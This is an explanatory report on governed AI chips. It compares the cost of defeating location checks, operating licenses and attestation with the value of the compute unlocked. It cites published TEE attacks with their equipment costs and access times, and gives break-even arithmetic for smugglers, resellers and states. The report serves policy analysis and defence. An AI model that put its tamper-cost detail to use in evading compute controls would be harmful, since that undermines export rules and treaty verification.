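# Comparing the cost of tampering with governed AI chips to the value of the compute it unlocks

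## What is a governed AI chip, and who would tamper with it?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running artificial intelligence models, such as Nvidia's H100 or its newer B300. A governed chip is an accelerator with a mechanism that reports on its use or restricts it, under a law, a license or an agreement between states. The mechanism might reveal which country the chip is in, or stop the chip when a permit runs out. Whether such a rule would hold against somebody determined to evade it depends largely on how much it costs to defeat the mechanism and how much the computing power gained that way is worth.

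### From chips to clusters

A single accelerator is of little use for the largest models, so manufacturers mount several in one server, commonly eight in the H100's generation. The server also contains ordinary processors, memory and very fast links over which the accelerators exchange data. Some newer designs link 72 accelerators in a single rack. Operators then network servers or racks into a cluster, which may hold tens of thousands of accelerators. Training a leading model splits one calculation across the cluster, and the chips constantly pass intermediate results to each other, so slow links can leave chips idle. Running a finished model depends less on the network, since one server or rack can often answer users by itself.

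Many users of this hardware rent it from cloud companies, which build the clusters and charge by the accelerator-hour, the use of one accelerator for one hour. Companies that specialize in renting out AI hardware are called "neoclouds".

### Why governments want the rule on the chip

The United States has restricted the export of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains why these controls are hard to enforce. They take effect at the moment of sale, when the exporter checks the buyer against an official blacklist. Within hours or days, and for a few thousand dollars, a smuggler can set up a shell company that isn't on the blacklist, and investigators may need years to expose it. In one reported case, a smuggler ordered 2,400 AI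 chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

Once a chip has left the country, neither the exporter nor the Commerce Department can reliably tell who has it. According to the working paper, this causes a second problem. Officials cannot tell harmless users from dangerous ones, so they apply the controls to everyone in a restricted country, which harms honest buyers and American sellers.

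The scale of smuggling is disputed. A June 1 letter to Nvidia from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cites several recent Justice Department cases alleging that Nvidia chips were diverted to China through Malaysia and elsewhere. According to the news site Infobae, Nvidia responds to such allegations by saying that the known diversion is negligible compared with the computing capacity China already has.

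A rule enforced by the chip itself would apply wherever the chip went. It could let the exporter know that a shipment had moved, or make a stolen one useless. Beyond export control, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the fuller study behind the working paper, foresees later use in international agreements on training AI models, where each party would want proof of what the others were doing with their hardware without having to open its own code and data to foreign inspectors.

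### Five governance functions

What the mechanism does is its governance function. Proposals for AI chips contain five:

- Location verification establishes that a chip is where its owner claims, or at least that it is not in a forbidden country.
- An operating license lets a chip run only while it holds a valid permit, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews from time to time.
- A cluster-size limit restricts how many chips can exchange data at high speed, so that their owner cannot combine them for the largest training runs.
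- A compute meter counts the operations a chip performs, so that an authority can compare the total with a permitted or declared amount.
- Workload attestation gives an outside party cryptographic evidence of what a chip is computing, such as the size of a training run or the dataset in it, without exposing the code or the data.

The best-developed of the five is location verification. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald describes a way to do this by measuring delay, since GPS signals are too weak to reach inside a data center and are easy to fake. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server times the exchange. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives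 10 milliseconds after the message was sent must come from within 1,500 kilometers. If the server were in Kuala Lumpur, that would rule out mainland China. Real networks are slower than light in a vacuum, so the chip is closer than this limit, but the limit still holds. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer. The proof of identity is still open to attack. Somebody who extracted a chip's secret key could leave a device with that key in Malaysia to answer the server, and take the chip to China.

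Operating licenses require a more elaborate mechanism. The January 2024 CNAS study sketches a hardened security module on every data center chip that would check for current firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware) and, if required, a current license. The module would block the chip from operating if either check failed. The later CNAS working paper describes a variant called offline licensing, in which each license authorizes a set amount of computation. The chip meters its own use and slows down or stops when that amount runs out. The same paper also proposes limiting cluster size by capping fast communication beyond a set number of chips, a number the exporter could later change.

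Workload attestation relies on a "trusted execution environment", a protected area of a processor whose reports an outside party can check for forgery. The reward for tampering varies greatly by function. Defeating a license lets someone use a chip that would not otherwise run, while defeating a location check hides the location of a chip that would run anyway.

The electronics industry already uses mechanisms like these. Apple blocks unauthorized applications on the iPhone, Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers, and many online games rely on a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. But CNAS warns that companies do not usually design such products to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. The owner of a smuggled AI server has that access, along with as much time and privacy as the work requires.

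### Tamper resistance and tamper evidence

A break is a working method of defeating a governance function on a chip. Designers can respond to the threat of a break in two ways. They can make the function harder to defeat, which increases its tamper resistance, or they can make attacks leave traces that an inspector can find, which is called tamper evidence. The wire seal on an electricity meter offers almost no tamper resistance, since anyone with pliers can cut it, but it provides tamper evidence because the meter reader will see the cut.

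Tamper evidence is the cheaper goal, and CNAS proposed pursuing it first. Chips that show indelible signs of an attack might be secure enough where someone can inspect them occasionally. Later generations of chips would add stronger protection, making inspections less necessary. In January 2024, CNAS estimated that the whole development effort would take leading firms 18 months to four years. No chipmaker has yet publicly tested that estimate.

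Tamper evidence is useful only if someone inspects the chips and the attacker minds being caught. The study therefore distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. The risk that inspectors will find a broken seal can deter an attacker who must keep the tampering secret. Only tamper resistance can stop an attacker who has already moved the chips out of inspectors' reach or no longer minds being caught.

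### Three attackers

In computer security, an "adversary" is anyone trying to get around a mechanism, even if they are not an enemy in any other sense. Three kinds of adversary have reason to tamper with a governed chip, and each weighs the cost of tampering against the value of the compute differently.

The first type of attacker is a firm that wants more compute than the rules allow. It might be an AI developer in a restricted country, or a domestic developer subject to a limit on training runs. Its motive is commercial, so it will tamper with a chip only if that is the cheapest way to get the work done. Otherwise it will rent or buy compute, or go without. Because it would use the method only on its own chips, the compute unlocked on those chips must justify the full cost of developing the method. The firm may also have customers, bank accounts and staff that prosecutors can reach.

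A reseller unlocks chips for many buyers, which spreads the one-time cost of developing a break across all the chips it sells. A method too expensive for any one customer can therefore be profitable for the reseller. Smuggling already supports similar intermediaries, though they currently sell access to hardware that has no locks to break. But the more customers a reseller has, the sooner the manufacturer is likely to learn of the method. If chips must renew a license, the manufacturer can then use the renewal to force a fix onto them.

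A state can do things that neither of the others can. It has its own laboratories and intelligence services, need not fear its own courts, and can give a finished break to its domestic firms for free. Most importantly, it may want compute for its strategic value, meaning its worth for military, intelligence or geopolitical ends beyond what it would earn in a market. A state may also work through a firm or a reseller, so an inspector who catches one of these may not know who paid for the break.

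In all three cases, it also matters whether the attacker already owns the chips. Attackers who don't must pay for the hardware and the smuggler, and risk seizure, before they can try to break the lock. A state that has signed a treaty limiting AI training, by contrast, would have data centers full of governed chips that it had bought lawfully and used within the rules for years. If it decided to cheat, it would spend nothing more on hardware. It would only have to pay to break the locks and face the consequences if it were caught. A lock strong enough to make smuggled chips a poor purchase could therefore still be too weak to deter a state from breaking a treaty.

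### What exists in December 2026

The nearest thing to a governed chip in commercial use is an Nvidia chip whose owner runs Fleet Intelligence, a tool that Nvidia introduced in December 2025 and made generally available in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes how it works. The customer installs an open-source program on its servers, which collects readings from the chips and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The program cannot alter anything. It supports Hopper chips (which include the H100), Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and on the last two it also checks cryptographically that the components are genuine and correctly configured.

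On November 30, 2026, days before its chief executive was due to testify in the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips in Commerce Department audits. The company also promised to keep checking customer sites after delivery. It said the tool covered more than 100,000 data center chips, which is a small part of what it has sold.

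Nvidia has not said when the requirement takes effect, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has disclosed no penalties. Fleet Intelligence estimates location partly from communication delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), but TecnoAndroid found that Nvidia had not specified how it would verify location in an audit. The tool only reports and cannot stop a diverted chip from working.

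Congress is close to making some such check compulsory. Legislators introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed it in March 2026 as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, recalls Nvidia representatives telling him that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed the story, so the only evidence for it is Foster's word. Better evidence of feasibility comes from researchers, who have already demonstrated delay-based checks on H100 chips. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, estimates that a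 software-only scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

The most detailed recent text of the bill is Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, filed in the House in June. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on data center AI chips sent abroad, while chips inside the United States are exempt. It defines the mechanism broadly enough to include periodic on-site audits, attestations by a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, and location checks by landmark server. It does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a geofence (which would disable a chip outside a permitted area) or a physical change to the hardware.

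Audits may be the weak point. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, and that a smuggler who is warned of an inspection can move the evidence.

The amendment would require the Commerce Department to assess stronger mechanisms within two years of enactment, and annually for three years after that. Each assessment would have to estimate what it would cost to tamper with or otherwise circumvent these mechanisms at scale. No government has published such an estimate. The department could make the stronger mechanisms compulsory within two years of completing the assessment.

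The bill is not yet law. Maggie Eastland reported in Business Standard on December 4, 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defense bill with minimal changes, after getting the consent of the last committee chairman they needed. The final text had not appeared and neither chamber had voted, although Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century. A separate Commerce Department rule, in force since November 19, already restricts remote access to advanced chips, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

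Foster wants to go further than the Chip Security Act, which would let officials find a diverted chip but not disable it. Infobae reports that he plans a bill for 2027 that would require each advanced processor to have an operating license and verify it before going online. Nvidia is unlikely to welcome the bill. In August 2025, the company said that its chips have no kill switches and should not be required to have them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

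Operating licenses and compute meters meant for export control or a treaty do not appear to be in wide use today. Some firms sell chips with features they can switch off remotely, but they do so for commercial reasons, and their customers have little incentive to get around the restrictions. Most of the comparison between the cost of tampering and the value of the compute therefore concerns controls that manufacturers have not yet added to chips and attackers who have not yet needed to defeat them.

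## How is the cost of a break compared with its payoff?

Nobody can yet observe what it costs to break a governed AI chip, but computer security researchers have been comparing the costs and rewards of attacks for half a century. Their work supplies most of the terms for a simple test of whether a break is worth its cost.

### From work factor to cost to break

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), advised designers to compare the cost of getting around a protection mechanism, called the "work factor", with the resources of a likely attacker. Sometimes a designer can calculate the work factor exactly. A four-letter password has 456,976 possible values, but its strength depends on who is attacking it. Somebody typing one guess every five seconds would need about 26 days to try every value, while a computer making a million guesses a second would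 need less than half a second.

Saltzer and Schroeder cautioned that the cost of defeating many mechanisms can't be calculated. There may be no systematic way to defeat them, so an attacker can only wait for the hardware to fail or search for a mistake in the implementation, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take. Most locks on AI chips would have this problem. An attacker would probably look for a flaw in the firmware or try to read a secret key out of the silicon with laboratory equipment. The cost of either would depend on mistakes the designers didn't know they had made.

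In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Stuart Schechter (2002), then at Harvard, defined a system's "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. Designers could not calculate this cost, so he proposed using a market to measure it. If a company offers $10,000 for a working attack on a product and somebody sells it one, the cost to break is at most $10,000, because a criminal could have bought the attack for the same money. If the company then pays $10,000 for every flaw reported, repairs each one, and eventually receives no more reports, the cost to break is now probably at least $10,000, because anyone who could have found another flaw for less would have had good reason to collect the reward. The security company RSA was already offering up to $200,000 to anyone who could break the keys used in its encryption system.

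An unclaimed reward is imperfect evidence that a break costs more than the reward. Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, points out that the reward only approximates the cost to break, because the finder also faces risks and transaction costs. Somebody who can earn more by exploiting a flaw, or by selling it on the black market, won't report it. Few people have both AI chips and a laboratory in which to attack them, so a reward could also go unclaimed because hardly anyone had tried. An intelligence agency that succeeded would have little interest in the money.

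Schechter suggested that a system costing at least $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief. He added in a footnote that this holds only if the thief cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts. Thieves usually can do so with a mass-produced product, so Ozment compares the reward with the total value of everything the product protects, across every customer and installation.

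AI chips are mass-produced, and a method that works on one chip will often work on others of the same model. The cost of a break therefore consists of a fixed cost to develop it and a per-chip cost to apply it to each further chip. A firmware flaw might take years to find and then cost almost nothing to exploit on each chip. A method that requires technicians to open every chip and probe its circuits would have a substantial per-chip cost as well as a fixed one, and would ruin some of the chips.

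### Why the cost must grow with the stakes

The economist Eric Budish applied the same comparison to Bitcoin, first in *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain* (2018) and then at greater length in *Trust at Scale* (2024). Computer operators called miners, rather than a bank, maintain Bitcoin's shared record of payments, the blockchain. They compete to add each new block of payments, and the winner receives a reward. Anyone who controls most of the computing power can rewrite recent entries and so spend the same coins twice.

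Miners keep joining until their combined costs equal the rewards, so the size of the rewards determines how much computing power protects the system. An attacker has to outmatch that power for as long as the attack lasts, so the attack is unprofitable only if the rewards over that time are large compared with what the attacker could gain. If the possible gain grows a thousandfold, the rewards must too. Budish estimates that deterring an attack worth $1 billion would cost about $2.6 trillion a year, and that deterring one worth $40 billion would take all of global GDP.

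Breaking a chip lock must likewise cost more than the attacker stands to gain. A lock on a million chips therefore has to be harder to break than a lock on a thousand, if one attacker could unlock them all. But the defender's costs need not rise in proportion. They do in Bitcoin, where the attacker and the defenders buy the same computing power at about the same price. Cryptography favors the defender far more. According to Budish, a brute-force attack on SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function, would take about 10^77 calculations, while a trillion times the computing power of Amazon's cloud business, running for the age of the universe, would complete about 10^45. A chip's physical defenses probably fall between these extremes, since a sensible attacker will bypass the cryptography rather than try to break it.

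Budish also contrasts Bitcoin with an ordinary bank. A bank robber has to overcome the guards and the police who come to help them, and then risks prison. Police and courts can protect many banks at once, so each bank needs fewer guards. Bitcoin in its pure form has only the equivalent of the guards. A governed chip in a country that enforces the rule has legal protection as well as its lock, while a smuggled chip may have only its lock.

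### The break-even condition

The comparison for AI chips needs eight quantities. The right-hand column uses made-up round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy, and they are not estimates of real costs.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of working, unlocked chips the attacker ends up with | 1,000 or 50 |
| c | Acquisition cost of each governed chip | $70,000 |
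| m | Per-chip cost of applying the break | $2,000 |
| y | Yield: the share of attacked chips that still work afterward, with the lock defeated | 0.9 |
| F | Fixed cost of developing the break | $20 million |
| P | Expected penalty for the whole operation: the chance of punishment times its cost | Zero |
| v | Value in use of each unlocked chip | More than $375,000 |
| a | Alternative cost: what equivalent compute would cost by the cheapest route that breaks no chip | $375,000 |

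To end up with N working chips, the attacker has to attack N/y of them, spending c + m on each. Adding the fixed cost and the expected penalty gives a total of (c + m) × N/y + F + P. Dividing that total by N gives the cost of each working chip, and the break pays when

**(c + m)/y + (F + P)/N < the smaller of v and a**

The right-hand side is the smaller of the two values because an attacker can always do something else. If a is below v, the attacker will get the compute either way, so a break is worthwhile only if it costs less than a. If v is below a, the alternative isn't worth buying, and a break is worthwhile only if it costs less than v. Locks therefore have a limited effect where the alternative is cheap, since raising the cost of a break above a may only send the attacker to a smuggler or a cloud company. To leave the attacker without the compute, both the break and the alternative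 must cost more than v.

Both v and a must cover the same amount of computing over the same period. The value in use should be net of electricity and other running costs, and the alternative cost should include any running costs the attacker would not have paid on the unlocked chips. Using a single v for every chip is a simplification. Fifty chips cannot train a leading model in any reasonable time, so for that purpose each may be worth much less than it would be in a cluster of 10,000.

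### A worked example

In the example, buying a chip and applying the break costs $72,000. One chip in ten doesn't survive, so each working chip costs $80,000. For an attacker who wants 1,000 chips, the $20 million fixed cost adds $20,000 per chip. The total is $100,000 per chip, compared with $375,000 for the alternative, so the break saves $275 million overall.

For an attacker who wants only 50 chips, the same break adds $400,000 to the cost of each one. At $480,000 per chip, the attacker would do better to pay for the alternative.

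The break-even number of chips is the fixed cost and penalty divided by what the attacker saves on each chip before paying them:

**N = (F + P) / (the smaller of v and a, minus (c + m)/y)**

The break-even point here is $20 million divided by $295,000, or about 68 chips. If the denominator is zero or negative, the break doesn't pay off at any scale.

Doubling the fixed cost to $40 million would raise the break-even point to 136 chips, which would deter some small firms but make little difference to anyone filling a data center. To deter an attacker who wanted 1,000 chips, the fixed cost would have to exceed $295 million, and for 10,000 chips, $2.95 billion. Budish found the same proportional growth in Bitcoin, although here it applies to the attacker's costs and not necessarily to the designer's.

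Unlocking more chips doesn't dilute the per-chip cost, m. Even so, multiplying m by ten, to $20,000, moves the break-even point only from 68 chips to 73. But if m rose above $267,500, the break would lose money at every scale. It would also do so if the yield fell below about 19%, because the attacker would have to buy more than five chips for each one that worked. A chip that destroyed its own secrets when opened could therefore be a strong deterrent even if opening it were cheap. This wouldn't protect against a software break that left the package closed.

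### When the attacker already owns the chips

For an operator that already owns its governed chips, c is the lawful earnings that the attack puts at risk, rather than a purchase price. These include the income from chips that the attack ruins and the income the operator gives up by moving chips from permitted to forbidden work. If the operator would also lose its other business when the attack is discovered, that loss belongs only in P.

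Suppose that an attacker already owns 1,000 chips and the attack puts $30,000 of lawful earnings at risk on each. The cost per working chip is then about $56,000, compared with $100,000 if the attacker had to buy the chips. Both figures are well below the cost of a $375,000 alternative, so the attacker would break the lock in either case. If the alternative cost only $90,000, only an attacker who already owned the chips would do so.

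How much an owner has to lose depends on what happens after discovery. Budish makes a similar point about Bitcoin, whose miners use equipment with few other uses. If an attack destroyed the value of that equipment, the attacker would lose the whole investment, not just the cost of running it for a few hours. In one of his calculations, this larger loss makes security about 2,500 times cheaper. An AI chip owner caught cheating could lose years of lawful income if the manufacturer could permanently refuse it licenses, but would lose very little if an inspector could only order it to stop.

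### The attacker's gain and the defender's loss

The formula doesn't measure the harm a break does to the government that imposed the rule. An attacker who saves $275 million might use the compute to design advertisements or weapons, and the saving would be the same either way. The government's loss could be close to zero or many billions of dollars.

The attacker's gain determines how strong a lock has to be to deter that attacker, while the government's loss from a break determines how much the government should be willing to spend on the lock. If a break would do only $10 million of harm, a government shouldn't spend $50 million to prevent it, however easy the lock is to defeat. If a break would do $5 billion of harm, a very expensive lock could be worth the money, but to deter the attacker, the break only has to cost more than the attacker would gain, not $5 billion.

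In ordinary theft, the attacker often gains less than the victim loses. Ozment notes that someone who breaks into a computer system still has to turn the access into money, which may be difficult even when the information inside is very valuable. Some attackers, however, gain from the damage itself. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, give the examples of a business competitor, who can benefit greatly from the victim's losses, and a terrorist, who wants to cause damage whether or not there is anything to steal. Budish makes a related point about Bitcoin, where an attacker could bet that the price will fall and then make it fall. A state that tampered with AI chips to gain on a military rival would likewise count some of the rival's loss as its own gain, which would raise v.

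### Uncertain success, resale and the defender's response

The formula assumes that the attacker knows the break will work. In practice, the attacker pays most of the fixed cost before finding out. If an attempt costing $20 million has one chance in four of success, an attacker who is indifferent to risk should treat the fixed cost as $80 million, the average spent for each success. In the example, this raises the break-even point from 68 chips to 272. A small firm might decide not to try even above that number, because one failure could ruin it. The risk would matter less to a state that could afford several attempts at once.

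The formula also treats N as the number of chips one attacker wants, but a reseller can combine the demand of many customers. In the example, no buyer of 50 chips would pay to develop the break, but a reseller with two such customers would be past the break-even point. A defender who estimates N from the size of a typical buyer's order will therefore underestimate the threat.

A reseller also risks discovery with each sale. Schechter and Smith modeled this problem for a thief who uses one unreported vulnerability to rob victim after victim until somebody discovers it. Assuming that all the victims are alike, they found that

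**value of the vulnerability = (expected loot per theft − expected fine per theft) / chance that a theft exposes the vulnerability**

Doubling the chance of exposure halves what the vulnerability is worth, even if the police never catch the thief.

The formula fits a reseller who unlocks AI chips in batches. In the example, a batch of 50 chips is worth up to $14.75 million to the reseller, which is less than the $20 million fixed cost. But if each batch carries a 10% chance of exposing the break, the reseller will sell ten batches on average, worth up to $147.5 million in total. To make the business unprofitable, the manufacturer would need about a 74% chance of discovering the break from each batch, which would be very difficult if the chips were in private data centers abroad.

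A reseller who expects the manufacturer to fix the flaw can try to unlock as many chips as possible first. Schechter and Smith also analyzed thieves who attack many targets at once, too quickly for a fix to save any of them. Each additional target still increases the risk of exposing the whole operation. If every target is worth the same and adds one percentage point to the chance of losing everything, the thief does best by stopping at about 50 targets. Investigators can increase that risk by sharing what they learn from each case, which leaves the attacker with fewer chips over which to spread the fixed cost.

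Discovering a break helps the manufacturer only if it can act on the discovery. A fix delivered at license renewal won't reach chips that their owner has disconnected and no longer needs permission to run. If the flaw is in the silicon, the manufacturer may have to wait for the next generation of chips to fix it, and the break will keep working on chips already sold.

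## What do breaks cost, and have attackers pursued the ones that paid?

The $20 million fixed cost in the worked example was made up, and hardly any governed chips exist to check it against. But academics have broken the server protections that some governance functions would rely on, and reported what their equipment cost. Companies have also spent decades selling locked hardware, such as graphics cards, game consoles and satellite television cards, to customers who wanted it unlocked. Their experience helps show when people bother to develop a break.

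### The 2025 attacks on server processors

The trusted execution environments that workload attestation relies on are meant to keep their contents secret even from the server's owner. Intel sells two versions, SGX and TDX, and AMD sells one, SEV-SNP. Nvidia's version, Confidential Computing, protects work on the accelerator but needs an Intel or AMD processor with its own trusted execution environment in the same server.

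In September and October 2025, university researchers disclosed three attacks on these systems, named Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each uses an interposer, a small device that sits between a server's processor and its memory. SecurityWeek reported that the Battering RAM device cost $50 and that WireTap needed less than $1,000 of second-hand electronics. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that their equipment also cost under $1,000.

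| Attack | Equipment | Access needed | What it compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | $50 | Limited physical access | Protected data on Intel servers, which an attacker could read and alter, and AMD's defenses against an earlier attack |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Physical access for under 45 minutes | The key that an Intel SGX processor uses to sign its attestations |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Physical access for 3 to 15 minutes, plus control of the operating system | Attestation keys for both SGX and TDX, signing keys inside AMD's protected area and, indirectly, Nvidia's attestation |

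The times are approximate. For TEE.fail, Goodin (2025) gives three minutes in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives about 15 minutes.

Earlier research had put the cost of a comparable setup at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs with tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated test equipment designed for other uses. Anyone who had relied on the earlier figure to judge a server's safety would have overestimated the cost of the setup by a factor of at least 170.

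The Intel key came from a machine that passed Intel's checks as fully up to date. It let the researchers sign false reports on behalf of any processor, including one with no protection. An attacker with many servers might therefore need to attack only one, at least until somebody noticed and revoked the key.

The researchers also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running a workload without protection, but they didn't extract a secret from an Nvidia chip. Goodin explains that Nvidia's reports are not tied to the virtual machine the accelerator is serving, so an attacker can use a valid report from a genuine accelerator elsewhere. The weakness affects the H100, H200, B100 and B200. It would be serious for workload attestation, because an inspector could receive a genuine report about the wrong chip, but it would not defeat an operating license that the accelerator checks internally, because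 the attack doesn't change what the accelerator will run.

Some attacks don't require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind attestation on Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors. An attack like this costs almost nothing per chip.

### "Out of scope"

The chipmakers replied that they had never promised to stop attacks like these. Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025), published on the day of the disclosure, that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. Arm took the same position on Battering RAM, according to The Hacker News (2025).

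Nvidia's position is less clear. It told Goodin that physical controls reduce the risk, but its white paper *Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* lists "basic physical attacks" as in scope, including interposers on memory. The paper excludes only "sophisticated" physical attacks. Nvidia can encrypt what enters and leaves its own chip, but it cannot fix the Intel or AMD processor on which the arrangement depends.

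In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2025) disagreed with the vendors' defense, writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". His objection is even stronger for governed chips. A cloud customer can reasonably trust Google's armed guards to keep strangers away from its servers, but a data center's guards can't be relied on to prevent tampering if their employer is the one evading the rule.

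The weakness will last as long as the hardware. All three attacks exploit the processors' memory encryption, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted result. Early versions of SGX used a stronger method but protected only a few hundred megabytes, and server chips must protect up to a terabyte. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that fuller protection would significantly raise the total cost of ownership. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it could not fix existing processors with an update, and *TEE Anchor* (September 2026) still describes the remedy as a hardware change.

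Chuang and colleagues suggest that, for now, users verify that a server is in a secure building before trusting its reports. That would help a cloud customer, but it is poorly suited to chip governance, where the server's location is often in doubt.

### What a thousand dollars leaves out

The $1,000 figure covers the equipment, not the full cost of the break. Six researchers wrote TEE.fail, most of them on salary at two universities, and they could build on WireTap. Academic papers on hardware attacks seldom report the hours of labor and almost never count failed projects.

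Suppose, for illustration, that an attack like this takes two skilled people a year, at $250,000 each including overheads. Labor then costs $500,000, 500 times as much as the equipment. If one such project in four succeeds, each success costs about $2 million on average, a tenth of the fixed cost assumed in the worked example. With the example's other assumptions unchanged, a $2 million break would pay for itself at seven chips, fewer than one server of the H100's generation holds. But no one has shown that a license check inside an accelerator would be as cheap to defeat as the attestation on an Intel processor.

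An attacker would also have costs that academics avoid. An academic demonstration only has to work once, on a machine the researchers know well, but a data center operator would need a method that technicians could repeat on different servers without crashing them during a training run. The operator might also have to rework the method after each firmware update.

Publishing an attack reduces the fixed cost for later attackers. The Battering RAM team released all the technical information needed to build its device, so a second attacker can skip most of the research and mainly needs parts and practice. Governments that encourage public testing of chip security get better information about weaknesses, but they also reduce costs for some of the people who would exploit those weaknesses, unless manufacturers can fix the flaws before publication.

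The per-chip cost of such attacks appears to be small. Ten thousand accelerators, at eight to a server, fill 1,250 servers. Even if every server took 45 minutes, as in WireTap, the work would take about 940 hours, or roughly half a year for one technician. The attacks don't require cutting into chips, so the yield should be high.

In October 2025, The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory, although attackers could have profited from it. The researchers demonstrated it on copies of BuilderNet, a part of Ethereum that processes millions of dollars each month, and of Secret Network, a blockchain with a market value of $57 million. Secret Network had already stopped accepting new operators after learning of WireTap. The lack of known thefts is therefore weak evidence that the attacks are hard to carry out, especially since a careful thief would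 leave little trace.

### Reading and editing the silicon

An interposer can only reach signals that leave the chip. If the license check happened entirely inside the accelerator, an attacker would have to find a flaw in its firmware, disturb the chip while it ran, or open the package and work on the circuits.

Chipmakers already open and edit chips to diagnose faults, usually with a focused ion beam, which can cut or add connections on a finished chip. A machine costs from several hundred thousand dollars to a few million, but commercial laboratories rent out time on theirs for a few hundred dollars an hour. An attacker's larger expenses are therefore likely to be skilled staff and ruined chips.

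In one of the better-known public examples, from 2010, Christopher Tarnovsky extracted secrets from an Infineon security chip used in personal computers. He had previously worked on pay-television cards, and the Associated Press reported that the work took him six months. Infineon said it had known such an attack was possible, but that the skill required made it unlikely to affect many users. The rarity of that skill would do little to protect governed AI chips if one person who had it worked for a company with 10,000 accelerators.

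Current AI chips are much harder to edit than the chip Tarnovsky attacked, because their circuits are far smaller. Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that these chips' finest features are below the resolution of the most common ion beam tools. Techniques for reading circuits are advancing faster than techniques for editing them. In 2024, a team led from Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute reported in *Nature* that it had imaged a small part of a commercial processor at a resolution of 4 nanometers, using X-rays from a synchrotron, a research machine the size of a building. Seeing a lock at that scale may reveal a design mistake, but it doesn't give the attacker a way to remove the lock.

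No public source gives a price for editing a lock out of a leading AI chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report based on a workshop of hardware security and policy researchers, lists robust protection against well-resourced physical attackers as an open research problem.

### Thousands of separate off-switches

Petrie proposes a design intended to make every chip expensive to unlock. Each accelerator would contain thousands of small "security blocks" among its ordinary circuits, instead of one security module. Each block would control a simple but essential component, such as part of an addition circuit or a switch that routes data.

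Each block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the licensing authority. The authority returns a license signed for that number alone, and the block checks the signature. As in offline licensing, each license adds to a usage allowance, and the block stops the circuit it controls when the allowance runs out. Turning the chip off resets the allowance to zero, and an old license won't match the new random number. The block holds only the public key for checking signatures, so an attacker who read every transistor would find no secret for forging licenses.

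Petrie estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The design is mainly meant to defend against a secret project with a $1 billion budget that aims to unlock at least 10,000 chips, so the project could spend at most $100,000 per chip.

A rough calculation suggests the design could make tampering unprofitable, depending on how long each edit takes and how often it succeeds. Suppose an attacker has to make 5,000 edits on each chip, at ten minutes per edit and $300 an hour for the machine. The edits then cost $250,000 per chip. If each edit has a 99.9% chance of success, all 5,000 succeed on fewer than one chip in a hundred. At 99.99%, they all succeed on about 61% of chips. Even then, with chips at $70,000 as in the worked example, each working chip costs about $530,000 before fixed costs, compared with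 $375,000 for the alternative. But if an edit took one minute instead of ten, the figure would fall to about $157,000 and the break would pay. Nobody has published either the time or the success rate for edits like these on a current AI chip.

Attackers would look for something cheaper than 5,000 edits. If all the blocks shared a logical flaw, one method might defeat them all. Someone who stole the authority's signing key could issue unlimited licenses without modifying the chip. Petrie recommends putting several different block designs on each chip, using separate signing keys for different batches, and requiring several parties to cooperate to use a key. These measures would help, but they would also complicate the chip and the licensing system.

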